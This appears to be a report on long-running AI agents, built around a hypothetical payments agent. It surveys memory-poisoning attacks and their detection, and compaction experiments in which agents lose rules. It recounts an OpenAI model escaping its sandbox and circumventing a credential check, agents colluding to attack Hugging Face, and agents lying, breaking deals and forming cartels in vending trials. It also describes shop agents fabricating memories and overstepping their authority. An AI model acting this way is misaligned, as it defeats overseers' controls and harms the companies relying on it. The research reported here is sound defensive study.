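| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

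The background columns are the relevant ones for a payments agent that starts work by itself. Every model did worse in those columns from the user's point of view, partly because OpenClaw shows the user little or nothing after a routine inbox check.

MiniMax's foreground result came from its tendency to print its reasoning in the reply. The model stored the false memory in nearly every case, but the printed reasoning gave the attack away. Zhang and colleagues point out that better-behaved models, which work silently and answer briefly, hide an attack better.

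The attack's success on the stronger models came mostly from training. Five simpler, handwritten attacks never got GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to store anything. But on Grok 4.1 Fast, a plain request to save the memory and not mention it fully succeeded in 78.6% of background runs. A company that uses a cheaper model may be exposed to attackers with no special skill.

The emails also worked on software that Zhang and colleagues had not trained them on. With GPT-5.4 in background runs, the rate of full success was 80.4% on NanoClaw, a smaller relative of OpenClaw, and 82.1% on HERMES. It was 85.7% on both OpenClaw and HERMES after the researchers replaced the built-in memory with Mem0.

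These rates are far above the roughly 5% that Dash and colleagues measured on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues used a different model and did not optimise their attacks. Where the memory was stored probably mattered too. Zhang and colleagues explain that OpenClaw loads its core memory files at every session but has to search for other notes. This may also be why earlier papers disagree about whether OpenClaw loads all its memories or only searches for them.

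### How far the MemGhost figures can be trusted

Three features of the test favour the attacker. The first is the choice of cases. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories, placed each one directly in OpenClaw's memory, and kept only the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. If the other 92 would all have failed, the 87.5% would fall to

0.875 × 108/200 ≈ 47%.

But a careful attacker could do the same screening on a private copy of OpenClaw, so the higher figure is fair for that attacker.

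Every run also began with a fresh workspace, whereas an agent that has dealt with Northfield for a year has a correct account number on file. In the multi-session tests, a larger store of harmless memories usually made a planted one less effective. Zhang and colleagues did not study how planted memories lose their effect over weeks of use.

Finally, the hostile email was already in the inbox. A company's mail filter might have stopped it, which would lower the rate for messages from unknown senders. A filter would probably do little against a message from Northfield's real mailbox, and Zhang and colleagues make the same point about compromised accounts.

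Both detectors missed many attacks. DataSentinel, a filter that inspects incoming text for injected instructions, missed 91.59% of the hostile emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the agent's whole trajectory, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw but 40.38% on the Claude-based agent. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases.

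None of these four percentages matches a whole number of cases out of 56, and three of them fit totals of 107 or 108. The defence tests therefore seem to have included the cases Zhang and colleagues used to train the attack, which may have made the defences look somewhat worse than they are. Including those cases seems unlikely to explain why a filter misses nine emails in ten.

A much simpler measure, having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done, worked better. It cut the attack's full success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 from 75.0% to 1.8% (one case in 56), and on the Claude agents to about 20%. But it did more to expose the attack than to prevent it. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and in 48.2% the memory changed a later answer. Someone still has to read the report and remove the entry. For an agent that works through the night, a clerk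 would have to do that every morning, even through months in which nothing was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemGhost only in isolated containers with invented users, so it harmed nobody. They planned to report their results to the developers before publication.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside research comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on its Defender security team's 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic. Some of these links opened an assistant with a prefilled request to summarize a web page and to remember the company behind it as a trusted source, or to favour that company in future. Many of these links came from "Summarize with AI" buttons on the companies' own websites.

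Microsoft counted about 50 distinct requests from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests tried to put passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers promote as a way to get a website cited by AI assistants, so a company needs no expertise to copy it.

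Unlike a poisoned email, the text reaches the assistant as the user's own request, because the user clicks the button. Even a model that had learned perfectly to ignore instructions in documents might still obey, because nothing marks the instruction as someone else's. The attack does require a person to click. The payments agent doesn't press such buttons, but a purchasing manager who uses an assistant to compare suppliers may well.

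Microsoft did not show that the attempts worked. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. It gives no success rate and does not say how many users' assistants stored a recommendation. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on biased advice is hypothetical. The finding does show that real companies tried to plant memories, and did so often enough for one security team to find the attempts in two months.

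The figure of 50 is a count of wordings, so it doesn't show how many people, if any, clicked on them. Because Microsoft looked at links in email, it would have missed any button on a web page whose link nobody had emailed.

### How common real attacks are

No one has published a reliable figure for how often attackers use memory poisoning. In IT Pro's article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using the technique widely. He says that those using it are mainly researchers demonstrating it, which gives companies time to prepare. The demonstrations fit that view. Rehberger, Unit 42, Cisco, and Zhang and colleagues all attacked test accounts or their own systems, and Microsoft's account of memory attacks on Microsoft 365 is based on reports from three researchers.

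*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's warning that prompted the IT Pro article, also reports no real victim. It describes an invented travel assistant that learns to recommend a fake booking service, and includes a short program that simulates it, which Faizan presents as a proof of concept. The simulated agent trusts whatever it stores because he wrote it that way.

Kasabji's opinion deserves some weight because security companies generally have a commercial reason to make threats sound more common. Attacks are also likely to have been few so far because agents with standing authority over payments are new, and a fraudster can still send a false invoice to a person.

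The lack of reported cases supports his view less than it seems to. Suppose the fraudster's March note leads to a wrong payment at the end of April, and Northfield complains in June that it hasn't been paid. The company would find a payment that its own agent prepared and its own clerk approved. As Kasabji himself observes, there may be no malware or stolen password to discover. Unless someone suspected the agent's memory, found the note, and traced it to a form that arrived three months earlier, the company would probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud or a mistake by the agent.

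Many companies could not trace it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts companies in its guidance by how well they manage agent memory. At the lowest level, agents share memory without validating what they write, and contamination between sessions is "indistinguishable from normal operation". Microsoft advises companies to log every time an agent creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, and to record where the memory came from, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The Northfield investigators would need the log entry from March, which a log started after the complaint would not contain.

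A rough calculation shows how much silence can hide. A successful attack becomes public only if the company notices the harm, traces it to memory and publishes the case. Suppose each of these happens one time in ten, given the one before. The chance that any given attack becomes public is then

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

and the chance that N independent attacks produce no public case at all is (1 − p)^N. For 100 attacks this is about 90%, for 1,000 it is 37%, and for 5,000 it is less than 1%. The three probabilities are invented, but with anything like these values, a complete absence of reports is compatible with hundreds of successful attacks and hard to reconcile with many thousands. Kasabji's claim that broad use has not begun could well be true. A claim that nobody has done it would go much further than the evidence.

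The calculation treats attacks as independent, but attackers who reuse the same text are easier to catch because finding one attack leads to the others. Microsoft found its 50 requests this way. They all contained phrases about remembering or trusting a source, and Microsoft published searches that other companies can use to look for those phrases in their own email. Such a search would miss the Northfield form, which contains a false statement about a phone call but no instruction to remember anything.

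## Long runs that go wrong without an attacker

A payments agent can also cause harm when every supplier is honest and nobody has planted anything in its memory. It may lose an instruction during a long job, or go further than the company wanted so that it can finish. OpenAI reported such failures in July 2026 in a model its own staff were using, and other researchers have tested parts of the explanation for them under controlled conditions.

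### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company, but still found behaviour that its earlier tests had missed.

In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better training method and had been told to post the results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to post results on GitHub, a public site for software. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from reaching GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a weakness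 after an hour and got out. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them. An automatic check for credentials blocked the attempt, but the model found a way around the check. It openly described this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

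OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further, added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories, and then restored limited access. It saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks between restoring access and the report.

The report names two causes. One is that the model keeps trying, which is a separate matter from having long-term memory. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when the sandbox blocked them, whereas this one often looked for another way. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a restriction. A model that gives up after one attempt gets past it 1% of the time, but for a model that makes 100 attempts the chance is

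1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The 1% figure is made up, and a model that learns from its failed attempts would probably do better. In accounts payable, an agent that stops when the payment system rejects a large payment leaves an unpaid invoice for a clerk to sort out. An agent that keeps trying might split the invoice into two payments, each below the approval limit.

The other cause is that models forget their instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered them less well over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer.

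How much each cause contributed is unclear. The model wrote out its workaround for the credential check as it went, so forgetting probably doesn't explain that case. In the GitHub case, the Slack instruction may have dropped out of the context window, or both instructions may still have been there and the model gave more weight to the contest's. OpenAI doesn't say which. The training result is the best evidence that memory mattered, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, and the new monitor could equally explain the better record since the model's return.

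OpenAI also chose the examples and gives no count of runs or failures, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. The events are believable, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, and other people saw the GitHub post.

A shared store can also let agents draw each other into such behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation on a hacking test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared repository of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked.

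### Whether agents lose sight of the goal

If an agent's instructions lose their effect over a long run, it might also stray from its main goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then received news articles and emails from staff and investors in favour of a different goal, such as cutting emissions, but no order to change. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its original goal. A fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it gives a score of 0.2.

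All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to ignore emissions completely, reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues link the drift to pattern-matching, because agents tend more to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions as the context grows longer.

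Those models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer ones in the same simulation for 30 steps. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, none of the models drifted beyond minor fluctuations. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had each newer model take over for the next ten steps. They measured drift from the current portfolio, so that a model could recover:

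drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total. A portfolio entirely in the right stocks scores 0, one entirely in the wrong stocks scores 1, and a split of 80% to 20% scores 0.2.

After the takeover, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Models that reason before they answer did better, although the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version of the test, which included a planned change of goal after 32 steps.

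A similar situation arises when a company replaces the model behind its payments agent and the new model starts with the old one's notes and skills. If the old model had gradually begun to accept invoices without order numbers, the new one might treat that as normal practice. But in this test Menon and colleagues put the complete history of a single run in the context window, whereas a memory store passes on selected notes. The effect also varied a lot between the trading simulation and a second one set in an emergency room. Their result makes inherited habits a reasonable worry for persistent agents, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

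Whether an agent keeps following an instruction also depends on what the instruction says. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests three models as coding agents whose system prompts conflict with values such as security or privacy. It reports that the agents readily abandoned constraints that went against those values but resisted pressure to move away from the values themselves. Violations tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure, so a check on the agent's first day could miss them. The paper includes only limited causal analysis. This drift can look like caution. For example, a payments agent told to print full account numbers in the daily report might start masking them, and the clerk who checks them against the bank file would have nothing to compare.

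There is fairly reassuring evidence that current models keep track of their goals over long runs. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents using GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 built three-dimensional browser games from an empty folder. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and the development logs show that the agents rarely lost track of the goal. They still built flawed games, and the best model met under two-thirds of the functional requirements. However, nobody in these runs argued for a different goal, and the benchmark grades the finished game, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent keeps to a prohibition for eight hours.

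### How a summary loses a restriction

An agent needs to know its goal to keep working, but it can finish a job after losing track of a restriction. Suppose a finance manager asks the payments agent to pay the month's approved invoices, but to hold all payments to Northfield until she has spoken to them. If compaction drops the hold, the agent can still see from the ledger which invoices are unpaid, but the ledger doesn't record the hold, so the agent could pay Northfield.

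Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, believes that something like this happened to her in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she wrote that her large inbox had triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. This explanation rests on her account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had earlier removed every instruction to be proactive. A lost instruction would also not explain why the agent continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. The incident is weak evidence about compaction, but it prompted an experiment that provides better evidence.

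In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the MemPoison group) gave an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B an inbox and a similar instruction. After about 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the conversation, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

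The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction and could have taken it for approval. Comparisons among the compacted sessions avoid this problem. The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, with the same summaries and the same mailbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. These 13 sessions suggest that losing the instruction wasn't the only problem. In one session, the summary also turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

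### Testing the cause directly

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) uses a more controlled design. Each run gives the agent a rule, then some ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule, such as a purchase above a $100 limit or an email to someone outside the company. The table shows how often each model broke the rule, with 27 runs for each figure.

| Model | Rule still visible | After compaction | Never given the rule |
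|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All models | 0% | 30% | 47% |

The last column matters because many of these actions are normal and helpful, and only a company rule forbids them. An agent that has lost the rule mostly behaves like one that never had it. DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than without any rule, which Chen attributes to summaries that present the forbidden task as pending work. But each figure is based on 27 runs, and the difference is six runs for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, so chance could explain it.

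Chen edited the summaries by hand to test whether the missing rule causes the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary left the rule out, and in none when the same summary included it. Which model wrote the summary also mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. A company that has a cheaper model write the summaries could therefore cause its main model to break rules it would usually follow.

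Where the rule is stored also matters. In a test with three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, because the harness left the system prompt unchanged. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user in conversation, and by 45 points when it came from a memory entry. For a persistent agent, a rule in long-term memory can return in the next session if the software retrieves it. The finance manager gave the hold on Northfield in conversation, so it can return only if the agent stored it.

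Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points and violations of general safety norms by six. Models often follow general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, without being given a rule. Most of the rules a payments agent must follow, such as approval limits and holds on particular suppliers, are company-specific.

Chen deliberately used short summaries, which exaggerates the problem for harnesses that write longer ones. When the limit was raised from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But most of the tests compacted the history only once, and a long job may need many compactions. Over four rounds of compaction, violations rose from zero to 78%.

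### Long tasks and real users

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on jobs that take hours. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message forbids copying the original or using the internet, and requires an original implementation. The prompt for writing summaries explicitly tells the model to include constraints that should persist.

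Even so, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never left out all three in a summary. Salle and colleagues explain that each summary builds on the previous one, so once a summary leaves out a rule, later summaries can't restore it.

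The loss is slower than simple compounding would predict. The first compaction kept about 69% of the rules. If each later one kept 69% of what remained, the share left after ten would be

0.69^10 ≈ 2%,

but the tenth summaries still contained about 36%. The average probably hides a split, in which some models lose the rules almost at once and others keep repeating them.

The loss hardly showed in task scores, which stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 however early the harness compacted the context. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly because the agents keep their work in files and can reread it. A finance department that judged its agent by the number of invoices it cleared could likewise fail to notice that the agent had lost a rule until it paid an invoice it should have held.

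Results were better with real users than on the benchmark. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone. The overall loss was 19% according to the first judge model and 24.5% according to a second from a different model family.

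The 81% is far above the result in *Lost in Context Compaction*, where summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average. In those tests, the researchers usually inserted a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and most of the models writing the summaries were small. The instructions behind the 81% were real ones about the work in hand, given in Claude Code sessions that probably used stronger models. Length also made a large difference in the paper's tests, where some summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the constraints. Calling the instruction an important constraint helped only a little, raising the share kept from 24% to 38% with one summariser.

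The figures from real sessions are probably the better guide for a well-built payments agent, though they come from programming and cover one compaction at a time. They still imply that a manager's instruction to "leave Northfield alone" has roughly a one-in-three chance of being lost at the next compaction. In systems that copy the summary into long-term memory, the agent could then resume the job the next morning from a record that omits the instruction.

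### Breaking a rule that is still in view

An agent can break a rule even when its context hasn't been compacted. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares how well models follow prohibitions and requirements as harmless text fills the context. Three of four models increasingly broke a ban on bullet points but kept starting their replies with a required status label. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed both rules.

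A plausible reason is that each time the agent follows a requirement, it adds an example to the context. After 50 replies with the label, an agent that continues patterns will include the label again, but 50 replies without bullet points don't state that bullet points are banned. The same might apply to a payments agent that must add a reference to every payment and must never pay on the last two days of a quarter. It would add references every day but apply the quarter-end rule only four times a year. Bullet points are trivial, however, and a model may follow a ban on payments more reliably. In Chen's test of a long context without compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule, although that context was only about 5,900 tokens long.

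Agents also break rules they have not forgotten. In the program-rebuilding benchmark, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in the context window. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may sometimes lead an agent to omit it from a summary, rather than the reverse, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

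This complicates any investigation afterwards. Suppose the payments agent pays Northfield despite the manager's hold, and that afternoon's summary doesn't mention the hold. The agent may have forgotten the hold, or it may have decided to pay anyway and left the hold out of the summary later. To tell which, the company would need a record of what was in the context window when the agent prepared the payment. Better summaries might prevent a repeat if the hold was no longer there. If it was, the company would instead need a payment system that blocks payments to suppliers on hold, whatever the agent requests.

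## Trials in which agents run a shop or an office

People can push a payments agent into bad decisions without committing fraud. A supplier asks for early payment, a manager asks for an exception, and both remember which requests worked last time. Tests that use a fixed hostile text leave such people out, but a few field trials have included them. The best documented trial involves a small shop in Anthropic's offices, which the company set up with Andon Labs, a firm that tests how well AI agents run businesses.

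### A month of selling snacks

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator and some baskets of goods. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow.

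The shop lost money, though Anthropic shows the loss in a chart without giving a total. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost.

Employees needed no technical skill to get discount codes from Claudius; they just asked on Slack. Others used the codes to reduce prices Claudius had already quoted, and some people got goods for free. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

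Claudius didn't keep to a good decision, whereas the danger in the attack tests was that a bad entry would last. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius failed to record the decision, failed to retrieve it, or had it in context and still agreed to the next customer's request. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the model too willing to agree, and also calls learning and memory substantial challenges in this phase. A payments agent with the same weakness might agree with the finance manager in March to stop paying Northfield early, then start again in April when Northfield asks.

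Claudius also produced false information unprompted. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs named Sarah, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with that team that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to normal.

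Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode, and a single case is weak evidence of how often such episodes happen. But the agent had written a false memory with no attacker involved. A provenance record would have listed Claudius itself as the source, and a company might well have trusted that source.

### What changed in the second phase

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a month | Several months, exact length not published |
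| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Memory | Notes | Notes, a customer database, reminders |
| Main tools | Web search, email, Slack, price changes | The same, plus a web browser, purchase costs shown with the stock, and payment links |
| Agents | One | A shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a seller of custom merchandise |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York, London |
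| Money | A loss, no total published | Few loss-making weeks by the end, no total published |

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) lists required procedures among the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius, the agent running the shop, had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. Unlike a saved note, a checklist in the prompt doesn't have to be retrieved before the agent can use it.

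The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, which is an approval rate of

8 / (8 + 1) ≈ 89%.

Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO agent, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. If a company has one agent prepare payments and a second copy approve them, the second could miss the same problems as the first.

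Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. In a message that Anthropic reproduces, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 for the quarter against a target of $15,000, and said that $12,287.25 remained. The correct figure was $12,350.80. The $63.55 error was harmless in a motivational message, but an agent that copied the wrong figure into its notes would use it as the starting point for its next forecast.

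Anthropic changed the models, prompts and tools at overlapping times, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. Anthropic says it also helped that its employees, who were the customers, had grown tired of pressing for deals, so some of the fall in discounts may not have come from changes to the agents.

The employees had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one of them claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted this without evidence and soon announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the actual CEO. The people overseeing the trial had to take back control. An engineer also proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone else pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job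 guarding the shop for less than California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both set-ups in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. One reporter presented it with forged board papers suspending the CEO agent's power to approve spending. This tactic resembles the Northfield form because in both cases an outsider used a document to make a claim about the company's own decisions.

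The reporters were trying to break the system and the sums were small, so the result doesn't predict what ordinary customers would do. The better results in Anthropic's offices also depended on a safeguard outside the model. Claudius couldn't access a payment interface there and had to go through a person for every purchase.

### The same business in simulation

Before the shop opened, Andon Labs had built a simulated one. In the original test, Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and have a second agent fill the machine. It could read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but it had a scratchpad and two databases for anything it wanted to keep. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was

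net worth = cash + money still in the machine + unsold stock at wholesale prices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, while one person who tried the task for five hours reached $844.05. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before the end of its runs.

Sonnet's shortest run began to collapse after a small mistake. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its instructions to fill the machine failed. The rules ended a run after ten days of unpaid fees, but the agent misread them as ending it after ten days without sales, and it announced that the business had closed. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to report this to the FBI. Each step followed fairly sensibly from the one before, and checking the delivery date at the start would have prevented them all.

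Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the context window filling up, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. The compaction experiments don't contradict this, because they tested whether an agent keeps a particular restriction, while Vending-Bench tested whether it keeps a business going. Agents also didn't always use the information they stored. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

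Those models are long out of date, and the benchmark has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and scores only the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

In a competitive version that Andon Labs reported in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same street. Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 18% of the $63,000 estimate, but the comparison is rough because the estimate wasn't made for a street with three competing machines.

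How Opus 5 earned the money is more relevant to a company than the amount. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. The 2025 models often failed because they lost track of the business, whereas Opus 5 pursued the score, which counts only money, for a simulated year.

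A model that behaves better can also score lower. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or power-seeking that the firm had found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, though it still joined some price cartels. It also earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. But a low score does not prove that a model is honest. Claude Fable 5 also underperformed, and it formed cartels in most runs, according to Distill Intelligence, a website that summarises company news.

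*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending businesses, makes the related point that final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Two payments agents could end the month with the same cash balance, one because it negotiated well and the other because it falsely told suppliers that late payments had already been sent.

### A shop with a lease and employees

Andon Labs moved from simulation to real machines quite quickly. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

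Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found contractors, interviewed job applicants and hired two shop assistants, whom it manages through Slack. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, describes problems with Luna's memory and consistency. Luna kept ordering candles, bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom but put them on sale, and made scheduling errors that closed the shop for several days. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) adds that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop sells no tea.

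The clearest memory failure concerned an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and dismissed the worker only after being reminded of it. The lapse worked in the employee's favour at first, but if a manager applies a rule only when someone mentions it, the outcome depends on who complains. In accounts payable, the same weakness could mean that late fees apply only to suppliers a clerk asks about.

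The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent of $7,500 a month is about $247 a day, and one assistant working an assumed eight hours at $22 an hour costs $176. That leaves $77 a day for stock, power and everything else, so the estimate is plausible only if the $500 is what remains after paying for stock. The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

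These losses are weak evidence about agents, because many human owners would also struggle to pay that rent by selling candles and board games. Andon Labs plans to replace the model whenever a better one appears, so the shop's results won't measure any single model's performance. People also share responsibility for Luna's decisions, because Andon Labs is the legal employer and its staff handle personnel matters. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says the shop has no clear purpose except marketing the company. If he is right, Andon Labs has some reason to publicise odd mistakes, and dull but costly ones may get less attention.

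Distill Intelligence lists another Andon Labs agent, Mona, with sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor. It gives no costs, so the sales figure doesn't show whether Mona's business makes a profit.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents much wider powers. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory files, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could talk to it too.

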